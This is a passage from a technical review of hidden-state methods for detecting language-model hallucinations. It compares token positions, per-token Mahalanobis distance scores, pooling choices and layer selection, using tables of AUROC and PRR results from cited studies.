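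The first row gives the most reason to doubt that the last token carries the error signal. It shows results for a probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so the probe can learn only how likely the model is to answer that kind of question correctly. With Mistral, this probe did as well as the last-token probe on Winobias and better on TriviaQA. With Llama, the last-token probe did better on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.10. A last-token probe may therefore be partly detecting the difficulty of the question rather than the error itself.

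In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) train a few extra vectors along with the probe and insert them into the model's input. Applied before the answer, this method beat an ordinary linear probe at the second-last token in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. This doesn't show that the earlier position is as good, because the probe changed along with the position, and the extra vectors alone raised AUROC by up to 0.113 at the second-last token. The comparison between Orgad and colleagues' first and third rows is cleaner.

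Orgad and colleagues probed every position and found that the error signal was strong right after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the answer, then fell and partly recovered towards the end. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* also tested the final token, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer, and its findings followed the same trends at all three. The signal could still be stronger at the answer, because a trend can hold at positions where detection is weaker.

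### When the model keeps writing

Finding the exact answer in a response takes a second model, and Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that it also requires knowing the correct answer. They instead cut the response at the end of its first sentence and read the last token there, reasoning that models often answer straight away. A simple rule ends the sentence at the first full stop that isn't part of an abbreviation, a decimal number or someone's initials.

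They compared the two positions on five question-answering datasets, with responses of at most 30 tokens. The table gives the average AUROC for their trained probe, which reads a layer chosen by an automatic rule, and for three scores that need no correctness labels. Local intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent directions in which hidden states vary around a given response. Predictive entropy uses only the model's output probabilities over several sampled answers.

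| Method | Llama: full response | Llama: first sentence | Mistral: full response | Mistral: first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

The probe gained 0.15 with Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.016 with Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to when the models stop writing. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the two positions are nearly the same. Llama often continues until it reaches the length limit, and may repeat itself, drift to another subject or contradict its own answer. The gain therefore comes mostly from correcting for this extra text, and should be small for a model that stops once it has answered.

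The probe works well at the end of the first sentence, where the last token is normally a full stop, so punctuation is less of a problem than it seemed. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that the token just after the exact answer did about as well as the answer's own last token. The error signal seems to last for a token or two after the answer and to weaken as more text follows.

Part of the gain doesn't come from hidden states, though. Predictive entropy, which doesn't use them, also improved by 0.18 with Llama, so shorter answers must be easier to judge by any method. Cutting an answer can also change what the detector is judging. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama wrongly began with "No", then said that both were American and correctly finished with "So the answer is yes".

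### Last token, mean or maximum

Two other studies compare the last token with ways of combining all the tokens. Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, did so for EigenScore and for their own detector, which compares a response with 50 others sampled at ten temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Both read the middle layer, and neither uses correctness labels. On a multilingual hallucination benchmark, EigenScore had these AUROCs:

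| Model | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.398 | 0.506 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.579 | 0.537 |

Their own detector was just as inconsistent, with hidden-state AUROCs between 0.362 and 0.569. Values this close to chance, and on both sides of it, can't show which position is better. The 0.326 is far enough below 0.5 to suggest a real pattern, but a reversed one, in which errors get lower scores than correct answers.

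Lu and colleagues had a much stronger signal. They trained probes to judge whether each step in the long chains of reasoning that models write before answering introduced an error. Each step was one sentence, and another language model, Claude 4.5, labeled the steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, the last token of the step gave an AUROC of 0.855. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the step's tokens, gave 0.862. Their own method, a weighted mean in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, gave 0.878.

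These differences are small. The main results for Llama have margins of error of 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, so the last token and the maximum are effectively tied, with the weighted mean slightly ahead. An average over the whole chain so far did worse, at 0.823, but it covers many sentences while the others cover one, so earlier steps dilute the signal from the current step. Within a single sentence, the choice of position or pooling seems to matter little to a trained probe. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) avoids this choice by giving its classifier both the peak values and the quantiles of the hidden states across tokens.

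For some models, judging a whole chain of reasoning from its end was harder than judging a single step. Lu and colleagues trained a second probe to decide at each step whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong. At the final step, it predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.727 for Llama, 0.811 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.922 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, compared with 0.878, 0.867 and 0.933 for the probe that judged single steps. The two tasks use different labels, so the gap is only suggestive, but for Llama at least, the end of a long text seems to summarize it poorly.

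### What a distance would find there

None of these studies fits a Mahalanobis distance to last-token states, and a brief search found no study that does so on a decoder-only model and compares the result with pooled or per-token scores. In a one-token response, the average and the last token are the same vector. Where MMLU answers are a single token, a last-token distance fitted to the same reference data would therefore fail as Vazhentsev and colleagues' pooled detectors did.

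The closest substitute for a density detector in Wang and colleagues' experiments is local intrinsic dimension, which also measures geometry without learning from errors. It scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at both positions, even where the trained probe reached 0.875. This result is discouraging but not decisive, because local intrinsic dimension measures how the states spread locally rather than how far one lies from the mean, and the rule for selecting its layer often gave a poor one.

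Their measurements of how far apart the two groups lie are more directly relevant. For Llama's last tokens, the variance between the correct and incorrect groups was at most 0.16% of the variance within them. Cutting at the first sentence raised this to between 0.4% and 3.4%, depending on the dataset. A probe can pick out the few directions in which the groups differ, but MD sums over all directions, so a shift this small could easily be lost in the total unless RMD's background happens to remove the variation that obscures it.

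For the same reason, the ranking of positions could change. Exact-answer tokens are names, numbers and dates, so they vary widely even when they are all correct. A probe can learn to discount that variation, but a density fit includes it in the normal spread. Final tokens are mostly full stops, so their states may form a tighter cluster in which an odd one stands out. But it might stand out because of how the response ended, regardless of whether the response is true. Suppose 5% of the reference responses hit the length limit, and that their final-token states average 1 along some direction while the rest average 0, each group with a variance of 0.01. A response cut off by the limit then scores about 16 in that direction, and one that ends normally scores about 0.2.

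Nor does reading the last token solve the shortage of reference data, since each response still supplies only one vector to the fit.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on real associations with the subject, such as naming a city where someone worked as their birthplace, from those with no such basis. Detectors worked better on last-token states than on the states of the tokens that name the subject. But they were significantly worse at catching errors based on real associations, whose hidden states resemble those of correct answers. A distance score would probably do even worse than trained detectors on these errors, because it can only flag states that look unusual.

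A distance may still work at a position where a linear probe does poorly. If errors scatter in every direction around the correct answers, a linear probe can't separate the two groups, but Mahalanobis distance gives the errors higher scores. The probe results are therefore more useful for choosing which positions to test than for predicting how well a distance would work there. The end of the first sentence is the obvious position to try first, because moving there helped both labelled and unlabelled methods and takes almost no extra work. The reference responses would also need to be cut at the end of their first sentence, or the detector would be comparing two different kinds of ending.

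## What changes when every token gets its own score?

If a detector scores every token, its designers don't have to predict where an error will appear. Vazhentsev and colleagues expected the informative tokens to vary from task to task, so they scored each token instead of pooling the tokens into an average vector or using a fixed position. Their basic score is the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD), and its relative version is ATRMD. Both compute a distance for each token and then average the distances. These scores beat pooling on every dataset except SamSum, but the researchers also changed the reference data, which may explain much of the improvement on some datasets.

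### From responses to a score

ATMD at a given layer $l$ takes five steps:

1. Give the model a set of training prompts and record the hidden state of every token it generates in response.
2. Grade each response with a quality metric and keep those that score above a threshold $\tau$.
3. Gather all the tokens of the kept responses and compute their mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$.
4. Compute the MD of each token in a new response.
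5. Average these distances over the tokens of the response.

Each layer has its own mean and covariance, so a 32-layer model gives 32 ATMD values for the same response. ATRMD also fits a background mean and covariance at each layer, using every token the model generates for prompts from another dataset. It does not filter these tokens for quality. It then subtracts each token's distance to the background from that token's original Mahalanobis distance.

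The threshold in step 2 depends on the dataset. For SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k, Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only the responses that exactly matched the reference answer. For XSum, SamSum, CNN/DailyMail, PubMedQA, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, they kept those with an AlignScore above 0.3. The selected responses stand in for training data because a language model's training data are enormous, usually private, and include material that the model handles badly. A text classifier usually has a small, known training set on which it performs well.

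Scoring tokens separately also removes pooling's bias against short responses. If correct tokens resemble the reference tokens, their average MD is about $d$, the number of dimensions, in a response of any length, though short responses still have noisier scores.

### Two changes at once

To measure the effect of the selection in step 2, Vazhentsev and colleagues also fitted "raw" versions of ATMD and ATRMD to the tokens of all training responses, right or wrong.

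Comparing raw ATMD with pooled MD shows the effect of scoring each token separately, provided that the pooled fit also used all responses. The difference between ATMD and raw ATMD shows the effect of selecting the reference data. Vazhentsev and colleagues plot all the scores layer by layer but discuss only the effect of selection. ATMD and ATRMD consistently beat their raw versions, with the largest gains, of 0.2 to 0.3 PRR, on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA.

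Those gains are large compared with the totals. On TruthfulQA, even a regression that combines the ATRMD scores of all layers reaches a PRR of only 0.251 with Llama and 0.293 with Gemma, and this regression usually does at least as well as the best single layer. Per-token scoring without selection therefore probably helped little on TruthfulQA. On MedQUAD the regression reaches 0.46 to 0.61, so selection may account for about half of that. The advantage over pooling on MMLU also suggests that selection contributed, because averaging can't hide much in such short responses. Selection mattered less on the other datasets, so more of the benefit there could come from scoring tokens separately.

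*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), a later paper by a different group, used ATRMD as a baseline with three models and six datasets and got much weaker results from it. The table compares ATRMD's AUROC with that of perplexity, which needs no reference data.

| Model | Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | Simple Questions | SciQ | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
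| Gemma 3 4B | ATRMD | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ATRMD | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | ATRMD | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

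ATRMD beat perplexity in one of the 18 cases, by 0.01. Four of its scores are below 0.5, so in those cases errors tended to look more normal than correct answers did. A different layer or set of reference responses might raise these scores considerably. Still, per-token scoring does not appear to be a reliable improvement on its own, and anyone applying ATRMD to a new model will probably need to tune it.

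### What wrong answers do to the fit

A short calculation shows why selection can matter so much. Suppose that an error shifts every affected token by the same vector, and that this shift adds $D$ to a token's expected MD when the reference data are clean. Now let a fraction $p$ of the reference tokens carry the same shift. They pull the mean towards the errors and increase the variance in that direction from 1 to $1+p(1-p)D$. The expected gap between an affected token and a correct one becomes

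$$\frac{(1-2p)\,D}{1+p(1-p)\,D}.$$

With $D=30$, as in the earlier example of a false detail, the gap falls from 30 to about 13 when 4% of the reference tokens are affected, and to about 3 when 20% are. It disappears at 50% and turns negative beyond that, so the detector gives errors lower scores than correct tokens. A detector fitted to mostly wrong answers could therefore have an AUROC below 0.5. Real errors don't all shift tokens in the same direction, so contamination should usually do less damage than this.

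The threshold also has to suit the task. Vazhentsev and colleagues varied it for two detectors that combine ATRMD scores from all layers with sequence probability. It had little effect on most datasets, but on MedQUAD a threshold of 0.3 was significantly better than the others. They explain that a threshold such as 0.1 lets in tokens from incorrect responses, while 0.8 excludes tokens from correct ones. ATRMD alone could be more sensitive to the threshold, because it has neither a regression nor sequence probability to compensate for a poor fit.

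All of this requires correctness labels, even before anyone trains a regression. The labels can come from reference answers, human annotators or a second language model. A user who has them could also train a probe, which could learn from the wrong responses that ATMD discards.

The labels apply to whole responses, so they are a crude guide to individual tokens. A maths solution that goes wrong only in its last line fails the exact-match test, and the fit excludes its sound steps too, while faulty steps enter the reference data whenever the final number is right. A summary with an AlignScore of 0.4 also passes, even if one of its names is invented. Exact match also rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so the reference data consist mostly of answers in the expected format, and the detector may flag an answer for its format alone.

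On six datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues used AlignScore both to choose reference responses and to judge the results. A detector could therefore do well on these datasets by reproducing AlignScore's ratings, including its mistakes. They also used ROUGE-L to judge the results on five of the datasets, but used only AlignScore on TruthfulQA, one of the two datasets where selection helped most.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) addresses the mismatch between response labels and token errors with multiple-instance learning, in which a group of items shares one label and the classifier must identify the items responsible for it. The method trains a detector on the tokens most indicative of the error in each incorrect response and the tokens in correct responses that look most like hallucinations. Part of this idea could be applied to a density fit by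 dropping the most distant reference tokens and refitting, much as the Minimum Covariance Determinant does for pooled vectors. This would remove some errors from the reference data, but also some correct tokens that are rare.

### One Gaussian for every kind of token

Per-token scoring gives the detector far more vectors to fit, but those vectors are more varied. Names, digits, punctuation marks and common words may each form a cluster, and ATMD fits a single Gaussian to all of them. In the introduction's two-cluster example, a single Gaussian has a variance of 10, so the cluster centres at −3 and 3 score 0.9 and the empty midpoint scores 0.

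A wrong token probably won't fall midway between two clusters, because a wrong year is still a year and should lie near the other years. The single Gaussian can misjudge it even so. If the cluster at 3 contains years, a typical correct year scores 0.9. An error that moves a year outwards to 5 raises its score to 2.5, but an error that moves it inwards to 1 lowers its score to 0.1, which makes the wrong year look more trustworthy than the correct one.

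The mixture of token types can also affect a response's score. Suppose that 90% of the reference tokens are words with values centred on 0 and 10% are digits with values centred on 5, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0.5 and the variance is 3.25, so a word scores 0.38 on average and a digit scores 6.5. A response with the usual share of digits averages 1.0, while an equally correct response with twice as many digits averages 1.6. On questions about dates or quantities, a detector could therefore flag a correct response as an error because it contains a higher share of numbers.

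RMD should reduce this effect, because the background data contain the same kinds of token. Suppose the background in the two-cluster example also has clusters at −3 and 3, but each has a variance of 4, so the overall variance is 13. The table compares plain MD, RMD and the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre.

| Token value | MD | RMD | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the centre of a cluster | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 |
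| 5, two units outwards | 2.5 | 0.58 | 4 |
| 1, two units inwards | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0, the empty midpoint | 0 | 0 | 9 |

RMD reduces the penalty on ordinary tokens at 3, but it still gives the empty midpoint the lowest score. It can, however, cancel directions in which token types vary but which are unrelated to truth. This could help a lot when thousands of such directions contribute to the total.

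RMD improved the average rank of Vazhentsev and colleagues' regressions on all layers' scores for both models, but the improvement was less consistent than they say. RMD gave a higher PRR than MD in 12 of 16 comparisons with Llama and in 8 of 16 with Gemma. The gains were much larger than the losses, though. On MedQUAD with Gemma, RMD raised the PRR under ROUGE-L from −0.357 to 0.610, while its largest loss was about 0.13. RMD is therefore the safer default, mainly because it avoids some of the worst failures of MD.

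RMD also did much better than plain MD in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which tested vision-language models that locate items on a computer screen. Plain MD had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.51, and RMD raised them to between 0.68 and 0.86. The size of this gain may not carry over to text, because errors in locating a button may differ a lot from false statements.

### Mixtures and nearest neighbours

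Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster solves the problem in the table, and the original method for image classifiers did something similar with one Gaussian per class. When Ren and colleagues introduced RMD in 2021, they used a single Gaussian over all classes only as the background to subtract. ATMD uses that kind of Gaussian as its main fit because generated tokens have no class labels. A user could create classes from token types or let a clustering algorithm find them. If all the clusters share one covariance matrix, each new cluster adds only a mean, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. A separate covariance matrix would add about 8.4 million more numbers per cluster.

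*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* fits two Gaussians per model, one to tokens from correct responses and one to tokens from incorrect responses. Each token is represented by measurements of its hidden states, such as how far its vector rotates at each layer, rather than by the hidden states themselves. A 32-layer model has 252 of these measurements per token. A trained classifier combines the distances to the two Gaussians with the model's own confidence. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 and were higher than ATRMD's in all 18 cases. The improvement can't be attributed to the second Gaussian alone, because the measurements and the trained classifier are also new. But the approach does use the incorrect responses, and a Gaussian is much easier to fit in 252 dimensions than in the hidden states' 4,096.

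Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumptions about the shape of the data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies one, the local outlier factor, at each layer alongside MD. This score compares the density of the reference data around a new vector with the density around its neighbours, so a vector in the gap between two clusters would stand out.

Nearest-neighbour search takes more computation than MD, which needs only a mean and covariance computed in advance. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), which studies driving images, makes this point about kernel density estimation, a related method that compares each new vector with every stored one. For 2,000 responses of 100 tokens each, an exact search would compare every new token with 200,000 stored vectors, about 49 times as much arithmetic as one MD calculation in 4,096 dimensions.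 The stored vectors would take up about 1.6 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. Approximate search would reduce the arithmetic, and keeping only a sample of the tokens would reduce both arithmetic and storage. It is not yet known whether nearest neighbours detect false statements better than a single Gaussian does.

### Average, maximum or something in between

The last step of ATMD, averaging over tokens, is also a choice. An average suits errors that affect much of a response, and a maximum suits errors that strongly affect a few tokens. The earlier example, with 100 independent tokens in 50 dimensions, gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

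| Error | AUROC of the average | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the expected MD of 4 tokens by 30 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Raises the expected MD of all 100 tokens by 3 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The maximum also has a length bias, in the opposite direction to pooling's. In this example, the highest MD in an entirely correct response is typically about 71 for 25 tokens and 78 for 100 tokens, because a longer response has more chances to include an unusual token. Where long responses also contain more errors, the maximum may appear to detect errors well partly because it tracks length. Agnimo and colleagues include the number of generated tokens as a baseline in their benchmark, which helps check for this problem.

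Other kinds of detector use more than the average. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains a classifier to score each token and takes the maximum, so one token judged hallucinated is enough to flag an answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the shape and tails of a response's entropy distribution carried information that the average did not. Token distances may behave the same way, but entropy comes from the output probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence.

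*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found the opposite for confidence scores on parts of a response, such as claims. Averaging the scores worked best overall, and taking the lowest one reduced the correlation with response quality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is partly because the quality measure was itself an average over the parts. One false claim in twenty barely changes such an average, but it is enough to flip a yes-or-no label for "contains an error". The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on whether the user wants to know how much of a response is wrong or whether any of it is.

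*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that how easily a hallucinated token can be detected depends on its position in the false passage. If only the first token has an unusual hidden state, averaging over tokens dilutes the signal more than the length of the error would suggest.

Averaging only the most uncertain parts of a response is a compromise between averaging every token and taking the maximum. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) computes each token's uncertainty from output probabilities, averages it over sliding windows of up to 50 tokens, then averages the most uncertain tenth of the windows. This should be less vulnerable than a maximum to a single odd token, but 50 tokens is long for a factual error. In the example above, a 50-token window containing all four affected tokens has a signal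 of 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the whole response and 6 for the four tokens alone. A window of five to ten tokens would be a better starting point for detecting a wrong name or date.

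## Do middle layers work better than the final layer?

Middle layers usually work better than the final layer if the detector scores each token and then averages the distances, but they usually don't help if it averages the token vectors first. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the PRR of both kinds of score across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The pooled scores (MD, RMD and RDE) usually did best at the last layer, while the per-token scores did better at inner layers than at the top ones. ATMD peaked in the middle in every case except Gemma on SamSum and MMLU, where it peaked at the last layer. Vazhentsev and colleagues present these results as curves, without listing the best layers or the size of the gaps, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

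Pooled scores did best at the last layer, but this is only weak evidence that the last layer is better, because outside GSM8k these scores were close to chance or below it.

Averaged vectors from a middle layer may still contain a usable error signal that a plain distance misses. The trained probe in *Grounding Probes* takes such vectors as input and reaches AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. Its task is easier in some ways, because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses and the model that supplies its hidden states also receives the source documents.

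### Why late layers might hide errors

The usual explanation is that training pushes the late layers towards representing the next token, since the model's output probabilities depend on them most directly. A distance measured there may mostly reflect which token comes next. Middle layers are further from the output and may hold more information about the text's content.

Mahalanobis distance (MD) divides by the variance in each direction, so variation in the next word can't dominate the score just by being large. But it can make an error harder to detect if the error moves the hidden state in the same direction. If an error shifts a token by 3 in a direction where correct tokens have a variance of 1, the shift adds 9 to MD. If a later layer adds enough word-to-word variation to raise that variance to 9, the same shift adds only 1. Rare but correct next words could also score highly and cause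 false alarms.

Averaging the vectors first would remove much of this variation. In a response of 100 independent tokens, the extra variance of 8 falls to 0.08 in the averaged vector. Reading the last layer should therefore hurt pooled scores less than per-token scores. This is consistent with part of the pattern, but it doesn't explain why pooled scores usually do slightly better at the last layer than at middle layers.

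The exceptions only partly fit the idea that the last layer mainly reflects the next token. If that idea is right, the last layer should work best where the model's output probabilities already identify errors. With Gemma, sequence probability had its highest PRR, 0.784, on MMLU, and ATMD did peak at the last layer there. But sequence probability did almost as well on TriviaQA, at 0.772, where ATMD peaked in the middle layers.

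Vazhentsev and colleagues don't test an explanation for their finding. They note only that it agrees with earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, who used a trained probe, and by Chen and colleagues, who used EigenScore. Neither method measures distance from reference text. A direct test would measure how well the identity or rarity of the next word predicts a token's distance at each layer.

The widely used Transformers library returns the last hidden state of Llama and Gemma models after a final normalisation step that rescales each vector, but it returns the inner states without that step. Differences between the last layer and the one below it may therefore reflect this rescaling as well as depth.

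Wang and colleagues hypothesise that middle layers hold abstract meaning and that late layers bring back information about specific words as the model prepares its next prediction. To test part of this, they trained linear probes on the layer that their selection rule picked in Llama 3.1 8B and on the three layers on either side. The probes were trained to classify answers as correct or incorrect on five question sets, detect sentences in which a random word had replaced the original, and sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic.

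The selected layer was best on four of the eight tasks, tied on one and narrowly behind on three. On news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984, so that task gives almost no evidence about the effect of depth. Scores varied more on the encyclopedia task, falling from 0.839 at the selected layer to 0.775 three layers later. These results support the claim that the selected layer holds information about meaning. They don't show what happens near the output, because the comparison stops three layers after the selected one and none of the tasks measures information about the next word.

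An experiment on images by the same researchers gives some indirect support. They trained probes on the layers of an image classifier and found that accuracy rose steadily up to the final layer. The probes had the same task as that final layer, which was to identify what a picture shows. In a language model, the final layer is used to choose a word, which is a different task from judging whether a statement is true.

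### What trained probes find at each depth

Most of the evidence on depth comes from trained probes, and it suggests that a broad range of layers past the midpoint works best. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), linear classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct work best on average at layer 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B. Across several models, the most reliable layers are between half and three quarters of the way through the network. Precision, the share of flagged answers that were flagged correctly, drops markedly in the final layers.

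Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, put the best region higher. They report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of a model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Their probe reads four layers between 60% and 85%, avoiding the very last layers because, they argue, next-token prediction dominates them. But on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, SAPLMA, which they describe as a probe on the last layer's state at the final token, came within 0.004 AUROC of their four-layer probe. If their version of SAPLMA matches that description, using the last layer did little harm on this benchmark. The two probes also read different token positions, so this isn't a clean comparison of layers.

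*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* also concludes that deeper layers separate grounded answers from hallucinated ones more strongly than early layers do. Its layer-wise probe averages the token vectors at each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, passes each average through a small neural network and adds up the outputs. The researchers based their conclusion on how much each layer contributed.

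This is weaker evidence than a separate test of each layer. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so a probe that reads all of them can weight one heavily and give little weight to another that would have worked as well alone. The researchers don't report scores for individual layers. "Deeper" could also mean three quarters of the way up, which would agree with the other studies. Their result counts against always using the exact middle layer, but doesn't show that the last layer is best.

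These probe results don't show which layers work best for a distance-based detector. Unlike a probe, MD can't learn to ignore variation in the next word, so using late layers could hurt it more. This may be why ATMD so consistently does better with middle layers, while some probes still do well near the final layer.

### Choosing a layer automatically

Even if inner layers work better, a user still has to choose one. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer for a trained probe was always an inner one, but which one varied considerably between datasets and models. They propose a rule based on intrinsic dimension, measured over a whole set of hidden states rather than around a single response. They estimate it from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours, which tend to be more nearly equal when the space has more dimensions. If the logarithm of the ratio of the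 second distance to the first averages 0.1, the estimate is about 10 dimensions, and if it averages 0.05, about 20.

Intrinsic dimension often peaks twice, once in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues attribute the first peak to meaning and the second to surface detail, so their rule, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), selects the earliest peak. To avoid stopping at a small bump, the rule checks a fixed number of subsequent layers, usually seven, and skips a peak if the dimension climbs steadily across them to a higher value. For example, if eight layers have dimensions of 8, 12, 15, 13, 11, 14, 18 and 16, the rule with a look-ahead of three selects the third layer, because the dimension falls after it. Choosing the highest dimension would select the seventh.

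The table compares the rule with four others. Each figure is the average AUROC of a trained probe applied to the last token of the response at the chosen layer. Curvature measures how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. Gradient consistency measures the extent to which different examples would push the probe's weights in the same direction during training.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Questions: Llama | Questions: Mistral | Summaries: Llama | Summaries: Mistral |
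|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak of dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Highest gradient consistency | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

The choice of layer clearly matters, since the worst rule lowers Llama's score by 0.12 on the question sets. But on those sets, FEPoID barely beats the ordinary method, which trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss on 1,000 validation examples. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the ordinary method was slightly ahead, at 0.711 against 0.706. FEPoID has a clearer advantage on summaries. It is also faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary method, though both are quick.

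FEPoID is attractive for a density detector mainly because it needs no examples of errors. Wang and colleagues tested it only for choosing which layer to train probes on, so how well it would choose a layer for a Mahalanobis distance is unknown. They also computed the dimension from one token per response. A detector that scores every token would presumably use all of them, which could move the peak to another layer.

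The curve of a geometric measure across layers can also depend more on the model than on whether its answers are correct. *CrossHallu* (2026) tracks how hidden states change between layers using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much movement it takes to turn one distribution of points into another. The changes peaked around layers 10 to 12 in one model, grew gradually towards the output in another and spiked early in two more. Within each model, the curves looked much the same for hallucinated and correct answers. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors, separated the two groups more consistently, especially in the upper layers of several models. A peak in a label-free curve is therefore a reason to try a layer, but the detector still needs testing there.

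Labels allow a more direct choice of layer. The span detector in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) averages the hidden states of factual tokens and of hallucinated tokens in a calibration set, then ranks layers by the cosine similarity of the two averages. It trains a classifier on inputs from the layers with the lowest similarity. This ranking may suit a distance-based detector less well, because it ignores how widely tokens scatter around each average. Two averages can point in very different directions and still be close relative to that scatter. A user with labelled responses would do better to compute the distance itself at each layer and compare PRR or AUROC on validation data.

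### Attention heads instead of whole layers

A whole layer may be too coarse a unit. The attention step in each layer has several heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens independently and produces its own, shorter vector. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) compares heads with layers in systems that answer from supplied documents. Its detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of vectors, to measure how far the response's tokens lie from the prompt's. The prompt serves as the reference text would in a density detector.

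They used labelled examples to find the heads whose scores differed most between hallucinated and correct responses, then averaged the scores of up to six of them. They chose layers the same way. The table gives AUROC for heads first, then layers.

| Model | MS MARCO | News summaries | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
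| Llama 2 13B | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.51 |

Heads did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but only about four of the gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. The biggest are on SQuAD with the two smaller models. Oblovatny and colleagues conclude that a layer's hidden state blurs a signal that individual heads preserve. This is plausible, since the hidden state sums the outputs of every head and all earlier layers.

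The advantage could also come from having more candidates, because the 7-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads and only 32 layers. Some of it may also not carry over to Mahalanobis distance (MD). Their version of MMD uses raw differences between coordinates, so a few coordinates with large values can dominate a whole layer's score. MD rescales those coordinates and may already avoid some of the blurring.

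One practical advantage of heads for a density fit is their smaller output. A head in these 7-billion-parameter models produces 128 numbers instead of 4,096, so its covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries instead of about 8.4 million. Even 2,000 averaged vectors would be enough to invert the head's matrix without jitter, so heads are an obvious place to retry pooled distances.

### Picking the winner after the race

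Comparisons between layers are prone to a selection effect. If researchers score every layer on the test data and report the best one, its score includes some luck. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test set has 150 incorrect and 150 correct answers. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the sampling errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 0.76 on average. Scores from different layers tend to be correlated on the same test set, so the real effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, the best layer would score about 0.72 on average.

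The same effect can create a false advantage for middle layers, because there are many of them and only one last layer. With 16 middle layers in this example and the same correlation, the best of them would score about 0.017 higher than the last layer on average, even though all the layers have the same true score.

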